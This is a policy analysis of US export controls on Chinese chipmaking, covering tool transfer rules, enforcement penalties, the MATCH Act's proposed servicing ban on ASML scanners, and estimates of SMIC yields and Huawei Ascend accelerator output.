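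Fabs use many of the same tools for old and new chips, so a company with both kinds of fab can order tools for the older one and later move them, or upgrade the older fab. Moving a tool to a different user or use within China can require a US licence, but American officials can enforce that rule only if they find out about the transfer. In 2022, one commenter doubted that the United States could control a tool once it was in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security called transfers within China a concern, but answered that toolmakers usually have staff at the customer's site and that Chinese import certificates, which some licences require, help to reveal diversion.

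US rules treat each building as a separate fab, which gives companies another opening. A chipmaker could put its older production in one building and its advanced production next door, then pass wafers between them. Since December 2024, exporters have had to treat physically connected buildings as one fab if a single chip can go through production in both, unless they can show that the building receiving the tool does no advanced work. The same rule gives other warning signs, including:

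- a fab that makes only older chips orders a tool designed for advanced ones;
- a distributor with no factory orders a machine that the maker normally installs itself;
- a new customer has the same senior managers or engineers as a company on the Entity List.

An exporter that sees one of these signs has to resolve it before shipping.

The December 2024 rule also contains an exemption for blacklisted fabs that do not currently make advanced chips. An exporter can send them less advanced equipment without a licence if it notifies the Commerce Department 45 days ahead, reports the installation within 30 days and confirms each year that the fab is not using the equipment for advanced chips. Only one company qualified when the rule came out.

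A fab's status can change quickly, as it did at Hua Hong, China's second-largest chipmaker. In April 2026 Karen Freifeld of Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had ordered several toolmakers to stop some shipments to two of the group's fabs. The group's contract chipmaking business describes one of them, Fab 6 in Shanghai, as a 28/22-nanometre plant on its website, but engineers had been developing a 7-nanometre process there since 2025 with help from a Huawei-backed toolmaker. The second fab was apparently still under construction.

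The department used "is-informed" letters, which require the companies that receive them to get a licence and are quicker to issue than a new rule. Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA were believed to be among the recipients. Some tools had already been delivered before the letters were sent, and Hua Hong may be able to buy replacements for the rest from Chinese or other foreign suppliers. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, told Freifeld that the letters would have no effect unless they also covered the toolmakers' overseas subsidiaries.

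### How much equipment China went on buying

China's purchases of chipmaking tools rose after the main US controls began in 2022. The House Select Committee found that Chinese chipmakers spent $38 billion in 2024 on tools from the world's five largest toolmakers, 66% more than in 2022. China accounted for 39% of the five companies' combined revenue that year.

Most of this trade was legal. The totals include tools for making older chips, which the controls deliberately exclude, and some buyers were probably stocking up in case the rules tightened. Spending is therefore a poor measure of how many advanced chips China can make. It does show that Chinese companies built up a large stock of machines, some usable for advanced chips, while the rules were still changing.

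The figures also help explain why toolmakers resist stricter controls. A company that earns more than a third of its revenue in one country has a lot to lose there, and an American company loses even more if its foreign competitors can fill the orders it has to refuse.

### Samsung's and SK hynix's plants in China

The end-use controls apply to fabs in China regardless of who owns them. Samsung makes NAND flash in Xi'an, and SK hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and NAND flash in Dalian. All three plants make chips advanced enough that the plants need US permission to get new tools, and they account for a large share of the two companies' output of these types of memory. Cutting the plants off from new tools would have hurt South Korea, a US ally, and raised memory prices worldwide.

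The United States gave both companies a one-year exemption in October 2022. A year later it made the arrangement indefinite by granting the plants "validated end-user" status. Exporters could then send them approved kinds of tools without applying for a licence each time.

The Commerce Department announced in August 2025 that it would end this status. It removed three plants in China from the programme at the end of the year, according to *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) by the US law firm Miller & Chevalier. The department said it would license what the plants needed to keep running but did not intend to let them expand capacity or upgrade their technology.

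Annual approvals replaced the indefinite status. In late December 2025 the United States approved tool shipments to Samsung's and SK hynix's Chinese plants for 2026, which avoided an immediate shortage of equipment and parts. But the companies now depend on a new American decision each year, which makes long-term investment in these plants much riskier. Annual approval also lets the United States hold the plants at their present level of technology without closing them.

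### Enforcement and the rules of 2026

The largest case involving chipmaking tools arose from a mistake about a product's country of origin. After the US added a Chinese customer, widely reported to be SMIC, to the Entity List, Applied Materials moved the assembly and testing of some partly American-made tools to South Korea. Its compliance staff treated the finished machines as South Korean and checked only whether their American parts exceeded the de minimis threshold.

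According to Miller & Chevalier, staff at Applied Materials had used a test of "substantial transformation", which customs officials apply to imports but which does not appear in US export rules. The Commerce Department considered the tools American products, so the de minimis rule did not apply and the company needed licences. In February 2026 Applied Materials and its South Korean subsidiary agreed to pay about $252 million, the legal maximum of twice the value of the sales (about $126 million). It was the second-highest penalty in the history of the department's Bureau of Industry and Security.

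A case against Bosch, the German engineering company, shows how far the foreign direct product rule can reach. Two of Bosch's German subsidiaries made sensors and car software in plants that used equipment derived from US technology. An older version of the rule, from 2020, covered sales of such products to Huawei. Bosch knew Huawei or its affiliates would use the products but did not obtain US licences. It paid a civil penalty of about $36 million in June 2026. The Commerce Department blamed the company's small export-control team, which lacked the expertise to deal with the then-new rule.

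Both cases involved large companies with compliance departments and lawyers, and legal tests that are easy to misread. Smugglers who use front companies and false end-user statements are harder to catch. The bureau received an extra $44 million for enforcement in the 2026 budget year and has asked for a further $215 million for 2027, which would more than double its enforcement staff.

The main US chip rule of the second half of 2026 covers AI chips, not the tools for making them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, restricts the supply of chips to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. It also requires licences to send advanced chips to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary of the changes, *BIS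 Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), lists no new control on tools. In early December 2026, the December 2024 rule therefore appears to have still been the latest general US rule on chipmaking tools, and the letters about Hua Hong the main addition since.

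## Cutting off service for tools already installed

Most controls on chipmaking tools keep new machines out of China but do much less about those already there. The United States bars American toolmakers from servicing tools in advanced Chinese fabs. The Netherlands and Japan let ASML and Tokyo Electron keep servicing their tools, even models they can no longer sell there, according to *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, is meant to end this difference.

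### What a scanner needs to keep running

An immersion scanner has to place each pattern within a nanometre or two of the one below it, on thousands of wafers a day, while its parts heat up and wear out. ASML and Tokyo Electron therefore station full-time staff at their customers' fabs.

Much of the work is replacing parts. The laser that supplies the 193-nanometre light uses up its gas, and its electrodes erode, so engineers have to keep replacing both. ASML's subsidiary Cymer and Japan's Gigaphoton make these lasers. Pumps, sensors and the parts that hold the film of water in place wear out too.

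Engineers also calibrate the scanner by measuring how far its patterns land from their targets and correcting the optics and the moving stage that carries the wafer. ASML writes and updates the software that controls all this. The scanner generates data as it runs, which ASML uses to improve its machines. The pseudonymous lithography engineer @lithos_graphein (2026) writes in *Lithography War* that even the fabs cannot see these data.

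### How quickly output would fall

Without service, some scanners would stop for good, the rest would be idle more often, and more of the dies they printed would be faulty. If a fab stripped 10% of its scanners for parts, the others ran for 15% fewer hours, and yield fell from 50% to 40%, the combined effect would be the product of the three losses. The fab would make about 61% as many working dies as before (0.90 × 0.85 × 40/50).

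Poor calibration does the most harm where a fab relies on multiple patterning, as China's advanced fabs must. If each of 34 patterning steps ruins 0.5% of the dies, 84% survive. If each step ruins 1%, 71% survive, and at 2% half do. A fab that makes older chips would lose far fewer dies, because those chips have few fine layers.

There is little evidence on how quickly tools would fail without service. ChinaTalk mentions unnamed experts who think they would be inoperable within a year, but it expects that Chinese fabs "will not screech to a halt". The nearest precedent is the American ban on servicing from October 2022. Chinese fabs have kept making advanced chips since then, which suggests that a year is too short for etching and deposition tools. The ban is a weak guide to scanners, because a fab could replace a failing American etching tool with one from Tokyo Electron or a Chinese company,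 but has no such alternative to ASML.

### What the MATCH Act would do

Michael Baumgartner, a Republican congressman, introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in April 2026. Its original text bans sales of "chokepoint" tools to any Chinese-owned fab, whatever chips it makes. A tool counts as a chokepoint if no "country of concern", a group that includes China and Russia, produces it in high volume and to the market leader's standard. The text also names specific tools, including all immersion DUV scanners, regardless of overlay error, and cryogenic etching tools, which cut deep, narrow holes in very cold wafers.

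A second set of restrictions applies to particular companies. It covers Chinese toolmakers and all fabs run by SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, the DRAM maker CXMT and China's main NAND flash producer, YMTC. Foreign companies could not supply or service anything there that is subject to US law, including ordinary tools with a trace of American content. Existing foreign-owned plants, such as Samsung's in Xi'an, are exempt.

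The bill defines servicing broadly. The definition covers repair, calibration, software updates, training and troubleshooting, in person or remotely, and sharing good maintenance practices.

The timetable for allies runs as follows:

1. American officials open talks with the allied governments at once and list the tools and fabs concerned within 60 days.
2. After 150 days they tell Congress whether each ally has adopted equivalent controls. They can extend this deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally is taking concrete steps.
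3. If an ally has not done so, they must extend US controls to its companies. They can claim jurisdiction over the machines themselves or restrict the use of essential American components in them.
4. They can lift these controls once the ally adopts its own, and must reimpose them if it later weakens them.

Lawmakers soon softened the House bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) gives allies more time and no longer names cryogenic etching tools, but it keeps the countrywide ban on immersion scanners. Industry had objected to the etching provision, but removing it was partly cosmetic because existing controls already kept these tools from Chinese chipmakers, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmakers amend new restrictions on Chinese chipmakers*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April by 36 votes to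 8, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50.

The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) stays closer to the original. It puts more weight on "positive incentives" for allies and requires officials to certify, before acting alone, that diplomacy has failed and that more delay would harm national security.

| | Original House bill | Amended House bill | Senate bill |
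|---|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to align | 150 days | 240 days | 150 days |
| Longest extension | 90 days | 60 days | 90 days |
| Servicing at the listed fabs | Licence required; officials refuse as a matter of policy | Licence required; no explicit policy of refusal | Licence required; officials refuse as a matter of policy |
| Chipmakers singled out | CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC, YMTC | CXMT, SMIC, YMTC, by reference to an earlier law | The same five as the original, in its opening statement |

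The amended House text differs from the Senate bill on servicing, though ChinaTalk calls the two chambers' versions identical in substance. The House text would let officials approve routine repairs while refusing upgrades, or permit servicing at one fab but not another. It also would not automatically cover Hua Hong and Huawei, though it would still cover any of their fabs that made advanced chips.

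In June Baumgartner proposed adding the amended version to the defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). Congress passes a defence bill every year, so measures attached to it have a better chance of becoming law. In early December Democratic Senator Ruben Gallego said that the MATCH Act was too broad and might have to wait until 2027, according to *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026), an article on the Dutch technology news site IO+.

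On 8 December a senior House Republican released a defence bill containing three chip measures, and the House could vote on it that week (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The MATCH Act is one of the three, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary of other outlets' reports. Neither chamber had held its final vote by the morning of 9 December, so the Act could still be delayed. Negotiators may also have changed its terms on servicing.

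### How many ASML machines are in China

*Lithography War* estimates the number of immersion scanners at about 350, worth more than $25 billion, or roughly $70 million each. Estimates of about 1,400 count ASML systems of every kind. Most of the difference comes from older and simpler scanners, such as dry DUV machines and those that use 365-nanometre light, which can stay in use for decades.

The smaller number matters more for AI chips, because only immersion scanners can print the finest layers of an advanced die without EUV. But the number of machines that would lose service differs from both figures. The bill's countrywide rules would cover immersion scanners in every Chinese-owned fab, and its rules for listed fabs would also cover the simpler scanners in those fabs. Machines in exempt foreign-owned plants would keep their service, as would most simple scanners in Chinese-owned fabs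 that make only older chips.

### The argument for a servicing ban

China cannot replace its immersion scanners, which is the best-supported part of the case for cutting off service. The same argument does not apply to etching and deposition tools. ChinaTalk judges that Chinese versions of these are at or near the standard that advanced chips require, though Chinese companies would struggle to build enough of them quickly.

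The argument for cutting off service also assumes that the fabs cannot maintain the scanners without ASML. ChinaTalk objects that most of the engineers who service them are Chinese, hired locally by the toolmakers or their subcontractors. These engineers would still be in China after ASML left, and the fabs could hire them at higher pay. Some specialised work, however, depends on staff from the Netherlands and elsewhere.

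Parts are harder to replace than people, although Beijing RSLaser, a Chinese company, might supply lasers, and unauthorised vendors already copy parts from leaked designs. ChinaTalk also finds the bill unclear on whether Cymer and Gigaphoton could keep delivering lasers. The amended House text partly clarifies this by requiring officials to consider DUV light sources, lasers and optics as possible chokepoints in their own right. Cymer is Californian, so US law applies to it directly, but Gigaphoton is Japanese.

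To be effective, a ban also has to start before fabs can prepare for it, and the bill's timetable makes that harder. With extensions, allies would have up to 240 days under the Senate version and 300 under the amended House version. A fab that bought parts at twice its normal rate for 240 days would begin the ban with about eight months of extra stock. Both versions mention the risk of stockpiling, and officials who extend the deadline must explain what they have done to prevent it.

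A service cutoff also requires the United States to be able to make ASML and Tokyo Electron comply. Their machines contain American technology, so Washington could fine the companies or cut off their supplies. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that this threat turns "a theoretical chokepoint into a real one", in a statement published with *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* (Michael Baumgartner's office, 2026). Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, also supports the bill, on the principle that the United States should try partnership before using its own law.

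The threat could fail if allied governments resisted. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. European governments told the companies to carry on, and Reagan withdrew the order within months. ChinaTalk considers the parallel imperfect because the United States has been negotiating over chip tools for years, and because Europe saw the pipeline as vital to its energy security, while scanner sales to China matter mainly to particular companies.

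### Dutch sovereignty and ASML's revenue

The Dutch government holds that it alone should decide what Dutch companies export to China. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in November the government called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners. The foreign trade minister, Sjoerdsma, planned to argue against it in Washington on 9 and 10 December. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, likewise said that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation. They object that the bill's deadline leaves the Netherlands a choice between adopting American policy and having Washington impose it. They can make this objection while accepting that China's chipmaking is a security risk.

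The bill puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to an estimate in IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Chinese customers accounted for about 30% of ASML's sales in 2025, according to the company's annual report as cited by Manufacturing Dive, and IO+ gives a more recent figure of about a fifth. ASML would lose future orders under a ban on new sales, and a ban on servicing would also end a steady income from machines it sold years ago.

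Supporters answer that American toolmakers have already given up this income. According to ChinaTalk, servicing tools in China brings in as much as 25% of an allied company's income. That figure is too high for ASML, which made 25% of its 2025 sales from servicing and upgrades worldwide. If China's share of that business matched its 30% share of ASML's total sales, servicing and upgrades there would bring in about €2.5 billion a year.

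### Could a ban help China build its own scanners?

*Lithography War*, by an engineer who claims 30 years' experience in the field, argues that a servicing ban would give China the technology it lacks. ASML controls the scanners' parts and data as long as it services them. If it had to leave, Shanghai Aishengna, a local toolmaker, could take over the machines and copy them part by part. The engineer thinks the machine data would be worth even more, because they would show a Chinese company how ASML finds and corrects weaknesses in its designs.

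This is one practitioner's view, and the pseudonym prevents readers from checking the author's experience or interests. None of the eight expert endorsements that Baumgartner's office published discusses what would happen to the abandoned machines. The argument also leaves open whether ASML could keep the scanners' data hidden, or switch off its collection, when it withdraws. It might be able to if it can already hide the data from the fabs that run the scanners.

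The fear that a ban would help China copy the scanners partly conflicts with the hope that it would stop production, because a scanner generates useful data only while it runs. If Aishengna kept most of the fleet running, China would gain the data, but chip output would fall little. If the scanners soon broke down, output would fall, and China would have parts to study but little new data. The worst case for the United States is in between, where China has enough working scanners to learn from and enough broken ones to take apart. China would have much less to lose by dismantling a scanner after a ban than it does today, when it would give up a productive machine and perhaps ASML's cooperation.

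The engineer also sees no need to hurry. The engineer writes that Nikon cannot get its immersion scanners into advanced fabs even though they are as good as ASML's, so a Chinese newcomer would find it even harder while its customers can buy from ASML. On this view, continued sales and servicing keep Chinese fabs dependent on ASML. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations disagrees. In his endorsement of the bill, he argues that China is exploiting gaps in American and allied controls to buy hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of advanced tools. He says that stopping these purchases is among the most important steps towards keeping the long-term lead of the United States and its allies in chipmaking and AI.

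## How many AI processor dies China can make without the best tools

In late 2023 Huawei began selling phones with a 7-nanometre-class processor that SMIC had made without EUV. China can therefore still make advanced logic dies, but without EUV each die is harder to produce and a smaller share of dies work. This hurts AI accelerators more than phones because accelerator dies are much larger.

### Printing lines finer than the scanner can

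Pitch, the width of one wire plus the gap to the next, measures how tightly a chip's wires are packed. The Rayleigh formula, k₁ × wavelength / numerical aperture, gives the smallest half-pitch that a single exposure can print. For dense lines, k₁ cannot go below 0.25, and fabs reach about 0.28 at best in volume production.

| | Immersion DUV | EUV |
|---|---|---|
| Half-pitch at k₁ = 0.25 | 36 nm | 10 nm |
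| Half-pitch at k₁ = 0.28 | 40 nm | 11 nm |
| Half-pitch at k₁ = 0.40 | 57 nm | 16 nm |

One immersion exposure can therefore print wires down to a pitch of about 80 nanometres. The wires in SMIC's newest process, N+3, are more than twice as dense. Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart a Huawei Kirin 9030 phone processor for the research firm SemiAnalysis and measured a pitch of 32.5 nanometres in its lowest wiring layer, as reported in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* Printing that pitch in one exposure would require a k₁ of 0.11 with immersion DUV, which is physically impossible, or 0.40 with EUV, which is comfortably achievable.

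SMIC gets round the limit with a form of multiple patterning called self-aligned patterning:

1. The scanner prints lines at a loose pitch, and the fab etches them into a temporary layer.
2. A deposition tool coats the tops and sides of the lines with a thin film.
3. An etching tool removes the film from all the flat surfaces, leaving a thin wall on each side of every line.
4. The fab removes the original lines. Two walls now stand where there was one line, so the pitch has halved.
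5. The walls serve as the stencil for etching the layer below, or the fab repeats steps 2 to 4 on them and halves the pitch again.

Each round halves the pitch, so one round turns 80 nanometres into 40, and two rounds turn 130 into 32.5. Ahmad and Wagner infer that SMIC uses two rounds for the transistor fins and the lowest wiring layer, and one round for the next two wiring layers, which have pitches of 38 and 40 nanometres. The thickness of the film and the precision of the etching determine the final spacing of the lines, so good deposition and etching tools can partly make up for the lack of an EUV scanner.

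N+3 fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, slightly more than the 108 million of TSMC's N6, an older process that does use some EUV. TSMC needs only one round of pattern doubling for the finest wires in N6.

### What the extra steps cost

The walls run in long unbroken lines, but a circuit needs wires that start and stop in particular places. The fab has to cut the lines with further exposures, and each cut must land on the right wire. Suppose two exposures each line up with the layer below to within 1.5 nanometres, the limit for the most strictly controlled scanners. If the errors are independent, the two patterns can be off from each other by √(1.5² + 1.5²), or 2.1 nanometres. On older machines with an error of 2.4 nanometres, they can be off by 3.4 nanometres. That is about a third of the gap between N+3's finest wires, which is about 10 nanometres wide.

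Each exposure also takes scanner time. Suppose an immersion scanner makes 4,000 exposures a day, or 120,000 a month. A 7-nanometre chip made without EUV needs up to 34 exposures per wafer, as noted earlier. At that upper figure, one scanner can handle about 3,500 wafers a month. It could handle about 7,000 if the chip were simpler and needed only 17 exposures.

Wafers also spend longer in SMIC's fabs than in TSMC's. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC needs about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend, Huawei's line of AI accelerators, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. TSMC takes about three months on similar nodes. A fab that starts 20,000 wafers a month would have 160,000 in progress at SMIC's pace and 60,000 at TSMC's. SMIC's engineers also wait longer to learn whether a process change has improved yield.

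The method can still produce somewhat denser chips. Ahmad and Wagner sketch a successor to N+3 with about 138 million transistors per square millimetre, similar to the N5 process that TSMC was already running in 2020. It would need a second round of doubling on at least one more wiring layer, and they expect it to take longer, cost more and leave less margin for error than the last step did. Epoch AI puts the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin accelerators at roughly 224 million transistors per square millimetre.

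### From a wafer to working Ascend dies

The logic die of the Ascend 910B measures 21.32 by 31.22 millimetres, or 665.6 square millimetres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined*. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best accelerator of 2025, joins two of these dies in one package. A common approximation for the number of whole dies on a round wafer is:

Dies per wafer = πd² / 4A − πd / √(2A)

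Here d is the wafer's diameter and A is the die's area. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. For a 300-millimetre wafer and a 910B die, this gives 106 − 26, or about 80 dies.

How many of the 80 work depends on the defect density, D, which is the average number of fatal flaws per square centimetre. If flaws fall at random, the share of dies without any is:

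Yield = e^(−A × D)

Yield falls exponentially with die area, so defects reduce the yield of large dies far more than that of small ones. Epoch AI illustrates this with Huawei's Kirin 9020 phone chip, which measures 137 square millimetres. If 70% of those chips worked, the same defect density would leave only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies working. At that density, 0.26 flaws per square centimetre, about 18% of Ascend 910B dies would work. A wafer would then hold around 320 working phone chips or 14 working 910B dies, which helps explain why SMIC has given most of its advanced wafers to phones.

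At 20,000 wafers a month, the fab starts 1.6 million Ascend dies. The next table shows how many finished 910Cs these would make, with two dies in each and a quarter of the packages failing in assembly. Industry sources gave the 75% survival rate to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, and SemiWiki quotes the CSIS passage that reports it.

| Yield | Flaws per cm² | Working dies per wafer | Working dies a month | 910Cs a year |
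|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.35 | 8 | 160,000 | 0.7 million |
| 20% | 0.24 | 16 | 320,000 | 1.4 million |
| 40% | 0.14 | 32 | 640,000 | 2.9 million |
| 60% | 0.08 | 48 | 960,000 | 4.3 million |

Each percentage point of yield adds 16,000 dies a month, so small improvements in cleanliness and process control have large effects. Halving the flaws from 0.24 to 0.12 per square centimetre would raise the yield from 20% to 45%, more than doubling output without new machines. Huawei can also switch off faulty cores and sell some imperfect dies, so the table somewhat understates the number of usable dies.

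There is little public evidence on the actual yield. Bloomberg reported a yield of about 20% for the largest dies that SMIC makes for Cambricon, a rival Chinese designer of AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. For Huawei, *How Far Behind Is China in the AI Race?* reports that yield rose from 20% to 40% by early 2025, with a target of 60%. A 40% yield on a die of this size would imply that about 83% of Huawei's phone chips work, which is possible on a process that SMIC has run for several years.

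Huawei has since made its dies smaller. The Ascend 950, its main accelerator of 2026, has two dies of roughly 400 square millimetres each, and Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason. About 143 such dies fit on a wafer. At 0.26 flaws per square centimetre, 35% of them would work, giving 50 good dies compared with 14 of the old size. The wafer would supply more than twice the area of working silicon, enough for 25 accelerators instead of seven before packaging losses. However, each accelerator contains less silicon, and McGuire notes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the 950 has less total processing power than the 910C.

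SMIC's lower transistor density makes the problem worse. A design with 90 billion transistors would take up about 400 square millimetres on the process for Nvidia's Rubin and 790 on SMIC's N+3. If both processes had 0.26 flaws per square centimetre, the larger die would reduce the yield from 35% to 13%.

### How many advanced wafers SMIC can process

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), also for SemiAnalysis, gives the most detailed public forecast. It puts SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres and below at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and calls the estimate conservative. It also says that at most 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for "millions of Ascend die per month". That cannot be right, because 20,000 wafers hold only 1.6 million dies even if every one works, but millions a year would be consistent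 with that number of wafers.

Industry sources similarly told CSIS that SMIC was aiming to make 50,000 7-nanometre wafers a month by the end of 2025, according to Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*.

Other figures suggest a much smaller capacity. SMIC aims to increase its 7- and 5-nanometre production fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, according to Tom's Hardware, which implies a starting point of about 20,000. The same article puts capacity for all chips at 22 nanometres and below at 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month in 2025 and 50,000 to 60,000 or more in 2026. If those figures are right, Patel and colleagues' estimate of 45,000 for the finest nodes alone is too high.

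SMIC's 7-nanometre output is hard to estimate partly because the company can use the same scanners for different nodes. By December 2024 it had enough immersion equipment for 85,000 wafers a month across its 14-, 7- and 5-nanometre lines, according to the CSIS passage on SemiWiki. The number that can be 7-nanometre wafers depends on how SMIC divides the machines and whether it has enough of everything else. Other tools were apparently scarcer than the scanners. Wccftech, citing CSIS, reports that SMIC overcame a key obstacle to expansion by acquiring American deposition tools and other equipment.

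That fits the rough calculation of scanner time. If each scanner processes 3,500 wafers a month, 45,000 wafers a month would occupy 13 of China's estimated 350 immersion scanners. Real fabs need more, because machines stand idle and some layers take longer. Most of the 350 are also busy making older chips. Still, China could make many more advanced wafers with the scanners it already has if it can keep them running and buy or build the other tools it needs.

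SMIC will also not remain the only producer. Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking tools in 2024, having bought almost none in 2022, and is equipping its own fabs. Patel and colleagues thought these fabs could overtake SMIC in 2026, while Tom's Hardware wrote in 2026 that two Huawei plants could exceed SMIC's comparable lines once they were fully running. Ahmad and Wagner write that SMIC is also licensing its two newest 7-nanometre-class processes to the Hua Hong group on the government's instructions. This may matter more for export controls, because restrictions on SMIC's fabs don't stop another company from using a process it has learned to run.

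### The dies that came from TSMC

Many of the Ascend chips that Huawei sold up to 2025 used dies made by TSMC rather than SMIC. According to Epoch AI, Huawei bought roughly $500 million of 7-nanometre wafers from TSMC through another company, Sophgo, in breach of US export controls. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million 910B dies, and Patel and colleagues put the number at over 2.9 million. Each 910C uses two dies, so if 75% of packages survive, the first figure is enough for 750,000 accelerators and the second for about 1.1 million.

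At a yield of 20%, SMIC would have needed about 180,000 wafers to make the 2.9 million working dies that Huawei bought. At 20,000 wafers a month, that would have taken nine months. The purchase gave Huawei that time to improve its supply at home.

The House Select Committee on China (2025) told the commerce secretary in a letter that the company TechInsights had taken a 910C apart in 2025 and had found that its critical parts came from TSMC, Samsung and SK hynix. The committee doubted that China could make the 910C at scale, "or even at all". One teardown cannot show what share of all 910Cs contained Chinese dies. McGuire nonetheless suspects that SMIC made few or no 910C dies, and cites the weaker specifications of the 950 as a sign that Huawei struggles to produce powerful dies in China.

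His suspicion is consistent with estimates of Huawei's shipments. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly single-die 910Bs, and would ship 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 would be 910Cs. These contain just under 2 million dies, or about 2.6 million after allowing for packages that fail, and the TSMC stock could have supplied all of them.

But Patel and colleagues also estimate that SMIC made enough dies in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and almost 500,000 910Bs, far more than Huawei could use that year. Making those 2.5 million or so dies would take 13,000 wafers a month at a 20% yield, which is within both estimates of SMIC's capacity. If they are right, Huawei entered 2026 with a large surplus of Chinese-made dies, but if McGuire is right, it had only its remaining TSMC dies. Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC stock to run out by about the middle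 of 2026, so Huawei's output from then on is a much better guide to what Chinese fabs can do.

### Why official and private estimates differ

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department's senior export controls official, told Congress that Huawei could make only 200,000 Ascend chips that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). Sources familiar with Huawei's plans put the number at 300,000 to 400,000, according to McGuire. RCR Wireless News' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips* cites a later Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025, and up to 1.6 million dies across the whole Ascend line.

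| Source | Estimate for 2025 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | 200,000 at most | Ascends Huawei could make |
| Sources cited by McGuire | 300,000–400,000 | AI chips |
| Bloomberg, via RCR Wireless News | About 300,000 | 910Cs only |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | All Ascends |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | All Ascends, including those with TSMC dies |

The estimates differ partly because they count different things. "Chip" can mean a die or a finished package, and Patel and colleagues' 805,000 Ascends contain almost 1.5 million dies. McGuire attributes to SemiAnalysis a figure of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025. Patel and colleagues give a similar range, 250,000 to 300,000, but for 2026 and assuming that Huawei has only Chinese memory.

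The TSMC dies are probably the largest source of confusion. If Kessler was counting only accelerators with Chinese-made dies, his 200,000 and the private estimates of 800,000 could both be correct. That distinction does not explain the difference between Bloomberg's 300,000 910Cs and Patel and colleagues' 653,000, and at least one of those figures must be far from correct.

Kessler's number is also a poor measure of SMIC's capacity. To finish 200,000 910Cs, Huawei needs about 533,000 working dies. SMIC could make these from 2,800 wafers a month at a 20% yield, or 1,400 at 40%. That is between 3% and 14% of its advanced capacity, depending on the yield and whether that capacity is 45,000 or 20,000 wafers a month. So if Huawei made so few 910Cs, either SMIC reserved nearly all its advanced wafers for other chips, or its yield was far below 20%, or Huawei lacked something other than logic dies.

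### Whether logic dies are the limit now

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, including about 1.07 million 950s and 430,000 910Cs. The *Wall Street Journal* has reported that Huawei expects to ship the same total. The table shows roughly how many wafers this requires if SMIC has to make all the dies. It also includes an assumed 40 million phone processors, because they come from the same lines.

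| Product | Wafers a month at 0.26 flaws per cm² | Wafers a month at 0.14 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950 | 4,800 | 2,900 |
| Ascend 910C | 6,800 | 3,000 |
| Phone processors | 10,400 | 8,800 |
| Total | 22,000 | 14,700 |

The lower defect density corresponds to a 40% yield on the 910C's dies. SMIC takes about eight months to finish an Ascend, so most of the accelerators finished in 2026 started as wafers between spring 2025 and spring 2026, and SMIC's capacity at the end of 2025 is the right one to compare with Huawei's demand. If that capacity was 45,000 wafers a month, SMIC could easily have met the demand at either defect density. If it was 20,000, SMIC could not have met the demand at the higher density, and at the lower one it would have had about 5,000 of those wafers left for other customers.

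Many other companies want SMIC's 7nm capacity. Cambricon alone aimed to deliver 500,000 accelerators in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) calls that capacity a more immediate constraint than China's ability to design chips. SMIC ran at 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and told customers to expect higher prices, according to *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026). That rate covers the whole company, though, and most of its wafers are for older chips.

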